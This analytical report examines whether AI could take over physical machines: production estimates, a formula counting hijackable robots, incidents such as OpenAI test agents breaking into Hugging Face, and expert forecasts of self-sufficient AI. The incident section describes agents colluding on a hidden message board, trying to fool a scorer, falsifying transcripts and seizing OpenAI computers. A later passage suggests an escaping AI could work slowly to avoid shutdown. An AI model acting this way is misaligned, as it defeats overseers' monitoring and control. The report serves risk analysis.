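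Better hands would further limit how many robots can be built. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière warn that designs like this could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. If a robot needed three times as many reducers of every type, existing factories could supply enough for only about 170,000 robots a year. So if Lee is right that robots need much better hands, their numbers may also grow more slowly.

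Reducers are much easier to make than chips, because their tolerances are measured in micrometres rather than nanometres and the work needs no clean room. Denain and Rivière think production will at least quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and could rise 10- to 30-fold in an emergency.

They then combine all this in a scenario in which demand jumps at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. Making 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Extrapolating from the wartime cases alone would have given 10 to 30 million. For quadrupeds, their central estimate is 8 to 15 million a year. For drones, 100 to 200 million a year looks achievable, partly because small workshops can assemble them.

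These figures assume that ordinary people manage and staff the expansion. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build robots, because this would start to matter only after many capable robots were at work. The growth models of Binder and of Davidson and Hadshar are based on that process.

*From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), by the research firm IDC, forecasts a much lower number, with shipments of just over 510,000 humanoids by 2030. This is compatible with Epoch's estimate because IDC is predicting sales, while Epoch is estimating what factories could produce if robots suddenly became far more useful.

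### From all machines to the ones that matter

An AI looking for machines to take over could ignore most of the 50 million robots made each year. A simple formula narrows the total down:

N = M × w × p × a × s.

M is the number of machines made, and w is the share of them that still work. p is the share of working machines that are mobile and powerful enough to do serious harm, a is the share of those that can act without a person, and s is the share of those that someone could reach through one supplier's software. Multiplying these five numbers gives N, the number of machines that meet all the conditions.

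If output grew at Epoch's rates, manufacturers made about 120 million humanoids, quadrupeds, wheeled robots and drones from 2023 to 2025. The percentages below are all assumptions.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in three years | 120 million | 120 million | 120 million |
| Still working | 50%: 60 million | 70%: 84 million | 90%: 108 million |
| Mobile and powerful | 1%: 600,000 | 3%: 2.5 million | 10%: 10.8 million |
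| Able to act without a person | 5%: 30,000 | 20%: 500,000 | 50%: 5.4 million |
| Reachable through one supplier | 2%: 600 | 10%: 50,000 | 30%: 1.6 million |

The high estimate is 2,700 times the low one. Uncertainty about the share of machines that still work accounts for little of that gap. The other three shares each change the estimate by a factor of 10 or 15, so a more accurate production total would barely improve it.

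There is some evidence on what share of these machines is powerful. In IFR's sample, professional robots made up less than 1 per cent of service robots sold, and most of the rest were too small to do much damage. Drones raise the share. If Epoch's 16 million includes first-person-view drones, about one in eight can carry a weapon. But those drones need a pilot, so many of the machines that are powerful enough are not autonomous. It is therefore better to filter each type of machine separately for power and autonomy.

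Take the humanoids first. Makers shipped about 54,000 from the start of 2025 to September 2026. Suppose 80 per cent still work. IFR's 7,000 full-size machines are about 44 per cent of Epoch's total for 2025, so suppose that 44 per cent are big enough to matter. If a tenth of those can do useful work without a person, and one supplier made 35 per cent of them, then

54,000 × 0.8 × 0.44 × 0.1 × 0.35 ≈ 670.

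Each step rules out far fewer driverless taxis than humanoids. If 90 per cent of the 10,000 taxis are roadworthy, all are powerful enough, and 90 per cent can drive at any given moment without help, 8,100 remain. Waymo has about 40 per cent of the vehicles, so its share is about 3,200, nearly five times the number of humanoids left.

The weakest assumption in the humanoid count is that only a tenth can work unaided. If a software update gave that ability to all of them, the count would rise to 6,700. The supplier's market share could also overstate or understate how many robots someone could reach, because a flaw might affect only one of the maker's models or might be in a component or AI model that several makers use.

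### Comparing the counts with the thresholds

Today's free-roaming machines might reach the damage threshold, but not the others. A few years ago, there were too few driverless taxis for an attack that needed 1,000 vehicles in one region. Now Waymo and Tesla have each registered about 1,300 in Texas. Controlling all of one company's registered cars would be enough for such an attack, but controlling 2 per cent of them would give an attacker only 26. A thousand taxis could block roads and hit people, but they could not load themselves with explosives, so whether they could cause a catastrophe would depend on accomplices and the target.

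Robotaxis would do little to hold off an army. UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* (2026) notes that Waymo needs people to help its cars remotely when they have trouble, and depot staff to charge and maintain them. Without the depot staff, the fleet would stop running within a day or so.

Military drones are more relevant to the force threshold. If software piloted a tenth of the first-person-view drones made each year, 200,000 of them could attack without a human pilot. The one-tenth share is hypothetical, and people would still have to charge, arm and launch the drones unless machines took over those jobs too.

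The 5 million industrial robots count towards the threshold for self-sufficiency even though they can't move from place to place, because a welding arm bolted to the floor can still help to build other machines. But they can't do the jobs around them, such as repairing a conveyor or laying a cable. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation would need millions of robot bodies for those jobs.

If 5 million humanoids were enough, the 54,000 shipped by September 2026 would be about 1 per cent of that number, which is between six and seven doublings away. At the rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable after a jump in demand, factories could make 5 million in about two to three years. A shortage of robots might therefore protect people for only a few years after robots became good enough to replace them. Lee's objections about repairs and unwritten know-how would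 remain, since neither depends on how many robots are made.

### What the machines are used for

The counts don't measure how useful the machines are. Denain and Rivière say most humanoids can't do much useful work, and that most buyers want them for research or marketing. This is consistent with Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026, when more than 60 per cent of shipments were for entertainment, research or collecting training data. Manufacturing accounted for 13 per cent and warehouses and logistics for 5 per cent, together about 4,000 robots.

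Even those 4,000 may do little on their own, since IFR says current humanoids often need a person to control them remotely. Factory and warehouse projects were still trials in the third quarter, according to ITHome's account of Counterpoint's data, and most of the growth came from robots that deal with the public in places such as parks and shops. This demand could disappear once the novelty wears off, or it could pay for factories that later make better robots.

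There are records of how much work driverless taxis do. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in September and gave more than half a million paid rides a week, or roughly 18 rides per car per day. State data for California show 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, but Hubbard (2026) points out in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the cars carried no passenger for nearly half their miles.

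Comparable records for humanoids would show how many hours each robot worked without help, how many people it took to keep it going and how often it broke down. Shipment figures include none of this. They do count the humanoids at the Chimelong theme parks in southern China, including at least one that demonstrates the tea ceremony. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 humanoids there by the end of 2026.

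## Incidents in which machines or software went out of control

When many machines share software or a network, they can all fail together. Five incidents between 2015 and 2026 give some idea of how quickly people notice such failures and what they have to do to end them. In two, researchers found a flaw before anyone is known to have used it to do harm. The other three were an ordinary power cut, an attack by people on an electricity grid, and an attack by AI agents that nobody had told to attack anyone.

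### Flaws shared by a whole fleet

In early 2026 a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, tried to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a games controller. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that this accidentally gave him access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch live video, switch on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes. According to the technology site TechSpot, he could also drive the vacuums. He reported the flaw to a news outlet instead of exploiting it.

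In *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI says that it found the flaw in late January during a routine review, that two outside researchers then reported it too, and that updates fixed it without owners having to do anything. DJI also says it found no evidence that anyone had misused the data. Gadget Review's *How a Software Engineer Gained Control of 7,000 Robot Vacuums* dates the updates to 8 and 10 February and says they left some problems unsolved. According to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026), DJI fixed one of those problems by late February and paid a researcher $30,000 for a single discovery.

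So the repairs took about a month, but it is less clear how long the flaw had existed before January. DJI and two outsiders found it within a short time, which suggests that a criminal could have found it too. DJI says the Romo is certified to three security standards. If it already held those certificates in January, the certification tests had missed the flaw.

The harm was small partly because the people who found the flaw were honest and partly because vacuums are weak machines. Someone who controlled all 7,000 could have spied on thousands of households but could hardly have injured anyone.

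A similar flaw in cars is more dangerous. In July 2015, two security researchers showed they could interfere with a Jeep from miles away while a journalist was driving it. Within days, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States. The company also had the remote access blocked on the mobile network, which protected the cars before anyone had repaired them. But the permanent fix was new software, which owners had to install from a USB stick or get from a dealer.

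Repairs that depend on owners can take a long time. If owners had repaired a third of the remaining cars each month, about 120,000 would still have had the flaw after six months. DJI could update its whole fleet much faster from its own servers. Updating robots only at wired charging stations, as Vermeer and colleagues propose, could slow a repair like DJI's if robots seldom visited the stations.

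### Robotaxis in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Waymo had hundreds of driverless taxis in the city, according to Fortune (2025), though it wasn't clear how many were on the road. Some stopped at traffic lights that had gone dark. Others stopped in the middle of junctions, and drivers had to swerve around them.

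The taxis could usually handle a dark traffic light by treating the junction as a four-way stop. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) cites Waymo's statement that they successfully handled 7,000 dark signals. But a taxi sometimes requests confirmation before proceeding, and the blackout led a great many taxis to do so at once. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, quotes Waymo as saying that this caused a backlog and delayed some responses. The blackout also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

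Suppose a fleet's remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive five. If a blackout raises that to 15, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 15 minutes for an answer. A company can run a fleet with few remote staff because cars normally need help at different times, but those staff can't keep up when the cars all meet the same problem at once.

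The taxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS points out that staff may have to free one car before they can move another, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

Waymo paused its service that day. It told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion or obstructing emergency vehicles (Waymo, 2025). Meanwhile, hundreds of police and fire crews directed traffic by hand. The taxis were back in normal service by Sunday evening, according to the technology site SiliconANGLE (2025).

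Anyone on the street could see the stopped cars, so no special monitoring was needed to detect this failure. Stopping is normally the safe thing for a robot to do, but here it caused the harm. Axios warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis would be a greater danger in an earthquake, flood or fire. An attacker might likewise be able to block a city's roads just by stopping the cars. An off switch that only cuts the power is therefore not enough for a fleet, because people also need a way to get the machines off the road.

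### Restoring power by hand

Three regional power companies in Ukraine recovered from a cyberattack because their crews could work without computers. On 23 December 2015, attackers used the companies' control systems to open circuit breakers at substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The companies sent crews to close the breakers by hand and restored supply within about six hours. They had to operate with less automation for some time afterwards.

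The San Francisco blackout lasted longer for many people, although no one had attacked the grid. The power went off at about 1:09 p.m., and some 21,000 customers still had none on Sunday morning, according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025). One likely reason is that the fire damaged equipment, whereas the Ukrainian attackers mostly switched it off. Crews can close a breaker in seconds once they reach it, but they generally have to replace a burnt-out transformer.

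The attackers also had no one at the substations. They could interfere with computers remotely, but they couldn't stop a van on the road or hold a door shut.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

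Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated what the agents did. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of this improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check that the agents were trying to pass.

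OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier occasions when its staff noticed something wrong.

| Date (2026) | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not know how serious this was |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
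| 5 July | Agents had overloaded an internal service, and responders found that they had taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, then resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected an intrusion | It removed the attacker from its systems |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
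| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to evidence that its agents were responsible | It stopped the tests and told Hugging Face, then told the public on 21 July |

OpenAI identified its agents nine days after the main attack began, 23 days after the alert of 27 June, and more than two months after the first message on the board, which dates from 12 May. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company failed to act on several warning signs.

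The second criticism seems more important. In terms of Chin and colleagues' control loop, OpenAI's sensing was poor during the attack, but in June its tools gave a warning and its staff correctly traced the cause. They then decided to let the test continue. In early July they intervened, but they treated the problem as a security flaw in one service and missed that the agents were cooperating. The agents had a new message board by 8 July.

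OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response, though this is easier to see in hindsight. A security team that receives hundreds of harmless alerts a month can't stop work for each one, and the technical report doesn't include the number of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless.

### How the attack ended

Language models helped Hugging Face notice the attack by sorting through its security data and flagging the intrusion, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company then closed the flaws, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected computers. The attackers' last recorded action was on the afternoon of 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Their first was about four and a half days earlier.

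The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that the agents carried out roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or about five a minute. People alone would have struggled to keep up. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the events in hours rather than the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help, because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. It used an openly available model on its own computers instead, and advises other companies to have one ready.

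It isn't certain how much Hugging Face did to stop the attack. Wijk and colleagues say that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, the day before the last recorded action. They don't know why so many ended together. An attack by agents that kept running might have been harder to stop.

The agents were still active from 13 to 19 July, when they worked their way into OpenAI's own systems and gained full control of a group of research computers. Chin and colleagues point out that one group can have control while another has lost it. Hugging Face had regained control of its systems by 13 July, but OpenAI didn't know for another week that it had lost control of its agents.

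OpenAI was still finding models to shut down nine days after it identified its agents as the attackers. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff disabled 311 file stores the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the family of models most responsible, but on 29 July it found another version and shut that down too. These models ran on computers that OpenAI managed, and there is no sign that they resisted the shutdown.

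The direct harm was limited. The agents took credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code from Hugging Face. The company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. OpenAI says its customers' data and services were unaffected, but it still calls the incident a "warning shot".

Most of what is known about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at the company, and their inquiry did not cover how it detected the attack or what it repaired. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say any removal important to their conclusions is disclosed in the report. OpenAI's account of the warnings it missed is probably accurate, since a company has little reason to invent facts that embarrass it, but it may have missed others. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent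 investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

The agents' own records are not fully reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, on a small scale, to deceive the scorer. An agent could try to deceive its human overseers in the same way, so people need records that the agents can't alter.

### Monitoring, hands and weak machines

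The table compares the five incidents. For the two flaws, the harm is what people are known to have suffered.

| Incident | What it affected | Time to detection | What ended it | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI vacuums, 2026 | Nearly 7,000 vacuums | Unknown | Reports from researchers and updates by DJI | Private homes exposed, no known misuse |
| Jeep recall, 2015 | About 1.4 million vehicles | Unknown | A block on the mobile network, then repairs by owners and dealers | None known outside the demonstration |
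| San Francisco blackout, 2025 | Some of Waymo's hundreds of taxis | Almost immediate | Waymo recalled the taxis while police and fire crews directed traffic | Blocked streets and about a day of disrupted service |
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | Power for about 225,000 customers | Almost immediate | Crews closed breakers by hand | Up to about six hours without power |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Parts of two companies' computer systems | Days at Hugging Face, nine days at OpenAI | Hugging Face cut off access, and OpenAI later shut down the models | Stolen credentials and data, and days of repairs |

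Monitoring mattered most for Hugging Face, because nobody would have noticed the attack without looking for it. For the vacuums and the Jeeps, outside researchers did much of the monitoring. In Ukraine and San Francisco the failure was obvious, and better monitoring would have done little for a driver stuck behind a stopped taxi. Those incidents required enough people in the right places to respond.

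Limited machinery kept the harm down in several of the incidents, though it didn't end any of them. The vacuums were too weak to hurt people. In the Hugging Face and Ukraine incidents, the attackers had no machines that could keep staff away from the servers or crews away from the breakers, so people could reach the equipment or disconnect it without physical resistance. None of the incidents came near the damage threshold, and none tested what happens when an attacker controls powerful machines on site.

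The recovery times also depend on the number of people available. San Francisco had hundreds of police and fire crews for hundreds of taxis. If the city had 20,000 robotaxis and half of them stopped, 500 crews that each cleared one every 15 minutes would need five hours. That assumes the crews could reach the cars through the jam and had nothing more urgent to do, such as fighting a large fire.

### How often this happens, and against whom

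We can't tell from these five incidents how common such failures are, because we don't hear about the ones that nobody noticed or that companies kept quiet. Five reported cases would imply about ten serious incidents in total if people hear about half of them, or about 500 if people hear about one in 100, and we can't work out from the cases which total is closer.

We also don't know how many fleets ran safely over the same period. Three of the five incidents happened within eight months of one another, but that doesn't prove the rate is rising, because there are more robots and AI agents than there were in 2015 and journalists pay them more attention. Measuring the rate would require companies to report every serious failure, including the ones they caught in time, and the hours their machines or agents had worked.

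The absence of a catastrophe so far is only slightly reassuring. If the chance of one were the same every year, ten years without any would still be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a yearly chance as high as about 26 per cent. The chance has probably changed, since both the machines and the software that might hijack them have changed so much.

A more capable adversary would probably avoid some of the mistakes that made these incidents easier to stop. OpenAI's agents generated so much activity that they crashed the service they were using, spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist, and got in each other's way. An AI trying to escape from people could work slowly, use fewer copies and wait until shutting it down would be too disruptive. The attackers in Ukraine didn't stop the crews from doing their job, but an attacker with vehicles or drones might.

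The defenders were also less prepared than they could have been. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day. Waymo is giving its cars more information about power cuts. OpenAI tested the monitoring it uses for its public products on records from the attack, and says the monitoring would have flagged much of what the agents did. In another test, the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT made them less likely to break into infrastructure during the same exercises, by a factor of up to 100 or more. OpenAI ran both tests after the attack, when it already knew what to look for.

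## Surveys and forecasts of robotic capability

Records of past failures can't show when machines will be able to manage without people, so researchers have asked experts for forecasts. AI Impacts, a research group, has run four surveys since 2016 of people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked them when machines could do all human work, which is the closest it came to asking when AI could keep itself going if everyone died.

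### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts asks some survey respondents when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. It asks others when every occupation will be fully automatable. The table shows the year by which the combined answers give each milestone a 50 per cent chance.

| Survey taken | People | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
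|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | about 2060 | 2164 | about 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first row comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and the third from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business site, gives its results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

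For that survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, or about 10 per cent, then removed people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the people who ran the survey think it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the conferences and journals AI Impacts used to build its list. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they appeared.

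The dates are less precise than they look. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some respondents estimated the chance of success within a set number of years, while others estimated the year in which the chance would reach a set level. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, combining 1,714 answers for the task question. An average can hide strong disagreement. If one researcher gives a 90 per cent chance by 2040 and another gives 10 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, though neither thinks the chances are even.

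Even the averaged forecast is spread over decades. In 2023 it gave a 10 per cent chance that machines could do every task by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. For occupations, the corresponding dates were 2037 and 2116. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing the range that covers the middle half of respondents and merging the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast.

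In the latest survey, researchers also estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the average was 18.3 per cent. The question set no deadline and did not cover how this would happen, so the answers don't show whether researchers expect robots to play a part.

### Why tasks and occupations are decades apart

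AI Impacts randomly assigned people to the question about tasks or the one about occupations, so the gap can't come from asking different kinds of experts. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, meant "task" broadly enough to include an occupation. If surgery is one very complicated task, machines that can do every task can do a surgeon's job. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in the latest survey it is 56 years later.

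The instructions on occupations told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so slow adoption doesn't explain the gap. The instructions also told them to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. According to the survey paper, it is unclear why the gap is so large.

Part of the reason may be that people answering the occupation question first consider particular jobs, including one they expect to be among the last that machines can do. Someone who has just pictured a plumber under a sink may give a later date than someone who has pictured a list of tests for AI models. If so, the later date reflects more thought about physical work in awkward places and would be the more useful of the two for robotics. But AI Impacts did not ask separately about physical work, so its data can't confirm this.

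Definitions also change as other writers repeat them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the gap as an example of how wording affects answers, but describes the task question as whether machines could carry out most professions as well as a typical person. The actual milestone, doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, is much harder, so readers of the review could think researchers expected the easier one to take until 2047.

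Forecasts on narrower questions are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. The median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expects 10 per cent. Experts can still disagree widely about a clear question. When the institute asked in 2025 how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, a quarter of the experts said at least 81 per cent and another quarter said 30 per cent or less.

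Epoch AI applied the same approach to robots in April 2026, when Denain and Rivière published a series of robotics questions on the forecasting site Metaculus alongside their estimates of production. Forecasters' accuracy on a question about robots in 2030 can be checked within a few years, whereas the 2098 forecast from AI Impacts' occupation question can't be checked within most respondents' lifetimes.

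### Two dates for self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee have both estimated when AI might reach the self-sufficiency threshold. In January 2026 Cotra wrote that AI might reach it within five years and was more likely than not to do so within ten. Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at under 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

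| Who | What machines must do | Must they already be in place? | 50 per cent date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | No | 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | No | 2098 |
| Cotra | Keep AI running and growing without people | Yes | Before 2036 |
| Lee | Keep AI running and growing without people | Yes | About 2076 |

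Cotra's milestone requires working robots, mines and chip factories, which makes it harder to reach than those in the surveys. But it is also easier in one respect, because an AI civilisation does not need hairdressers or primary school teachers. Self-sufficiency could therefore arrive before or after either survey date.

Survey respondents also answer on the assumption that science continues without serious disruption. Lee's 10 to 20 per cent for "never" is unconditional. Comparing the two kinds of forecast requires an estimate of how likely a disruption is. If war or regulation had a 20 per cent chance of preventing full automation before 2042, the researchers' 50 per cent for that year would fall to 40 per cent.

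In a discussion with Cotra, Lee estimated that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. Subtracting that from his median of 2076 puts the first such robot at around 2056 to 2066.

Cotra thinks millions of robots would be enough, but disagreement about the number needed explains little of the 40 years between their dates. If the stock of robots doubles every year, even a hundredfold difference in that number adds less than seven years. They must therefore disagree mostly about when robots will be good enough, which depends on their views about hands, repairs and know-how.

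Cotra's forecast also includes a route that needs few ordinary robots, in which superintelligent AIs might direct laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. Lee accepts that clever enough AI would probably find some way to do without people, but says doing so might need technology that takes decades to develop. Slow progress in humanoid robots would be evidence against Cotra's main route but only weak evidence about the one that uses tiny machines.

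Waiting will settle the disagreement only slowly. Suppose Cotra gives a 55 per cent chance of self-sufficient AI by 2036 and Lee gives 5 per cent. If it existed by then, Cotra would have given that outcome 11 times the probability Lee did. If it didn't, Lee would have given that outcome only about twice the probability Cotra did, so ten years without self-sufficient AI would be fairly weak evidence for his view.

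The number of humanoid robots is an earlier sign, since Lee said a rapid rise would be evidence against his view. Makers may ship three times as many this year as last, but Lee meant robots that employers could put straight into a growing share of jobs, and few of today's humanoids do that kind of work.

### The record on physical machines

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, and respondents expected AI to reach 20 of them within ten years. Several of the milestones involved physical work. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop worker by about 2022. Their dates were 2027 for driving a truck, 2031 for working in a shop and 2053 for performing surgery.

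The laundry forecast was too early. In 2026, π0.7 folded T-shirts only as reliably as people operating the same arms remotely, who are probably much slower than shop workers using their hands. The same survey gave 2026 as the date for AI to write a good high-school essay, which language models could do by about the end of 2022. The forecasts therefore seem to have been about four years too late for essays and at least four years too early for laundry. Two milestones out of 32 are only an illustration, but the same group forecast both in the same year, so general optimism or pessimism about AI can't explain the difference.

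Forecasts have often put the arrival of driverless cars far too early. In 2016 Ford said it would have cars without steering wheels carrying paying passengers by 2021, but Argo AI, the self-driving company it had backed, closed in 2022. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, because a software update would convert cars that people already owned. In November 2026 Tesla had 1,302 driverless vehicles registered in Texas.

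These are famous failures, and people remember bold predictions that failed better than cautious ones that came true. They also combine the question of when the technology would work with the question of when it would be widely used. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, so a forecast that the technology would work somewhere by then would have been right. Six years later, the company had only about 4,000 cars. AI Impacts asks for forecasts of feasibility, which could therefore be accurate and still be years too early for a threshold that depends on how many machines are in use.

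Starship's delivery robots are another example of this delay. Lee wrongly expected them to spread everywhere. They already worked when he saw them, and he doesn't think they needed any major technical breakthrough. He concludes that physical technology always takes longer than people expect.

That rule may not fully apply to self-sufficient AI. A robot that could help build chip factories would be worth far more to its buyers than one that delivers meals. Lee's examples are also single-purpose machines, each of which needed its own engineering and customers, whereas an improvement in general-purpose robots could open many markets at once.

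### The record on software

Recent forecasts about AI as a whole, by contrast, have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who expected the progress these leaders predicted for the next six months to take between six and 18 months would have done quite well.

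In March 2025 Todd argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and some readers accused him of believing company hype. He acknowledges that the figures he gave for the end of 2026 were too low.

Taking up to three times as long as forecast is a small delay compared with that of robotaxis. Musk allowed about 20 months for a million robotaxis, and more than four times as long has now passed. The forecasts Todd discusses rest on advances such as larger training runs and better software agents. Companies can copy these advances to every user at once, but they can't do that with hardware such as a gearbox.

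Experts have similarly revised their forecasts in AI Impacts' surveys. Between 2016 and the end of 2024, the date by which they expected machines to be able to do every task moved 19 years earlier, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to about 18. Had the forecast date stayed the same, the wait would have fallen only to about 37 years. The forecast date for automating every occupation moved 40 years earlier over the same period, but its trend was less steady, since it had moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022.

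Some forecasters have become much more worried this autumn. METR concluded in a report on 5 November that AI development at Anthropic was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She expects that AIs produced by such a process could quickly invent new weapons and easily overpower humanity. Her forecast does not cover whether they could sustain themselves without people.

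The evidence for the speed-up is also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report, saying the data could help competitors. Cotra herself has called for far more and better evidence.

If software is advancing twice as fast, self-sufficiency may not arrive twice as soon. Suppose AI will be clever enough to run its own supply chain in five years, and the machines will be ready in ten. Self-sufficiency would then arrive in ten years, even if the software took half as long. If the machines took twice as long, it would arrive in 20. Faster software would then bring self-sufficiency sooner only if it also sped up the machines, by making existing robots useful or by designing better ones. How much it would speed them up depends on whether Cotra is right that robots mainly lack good software.
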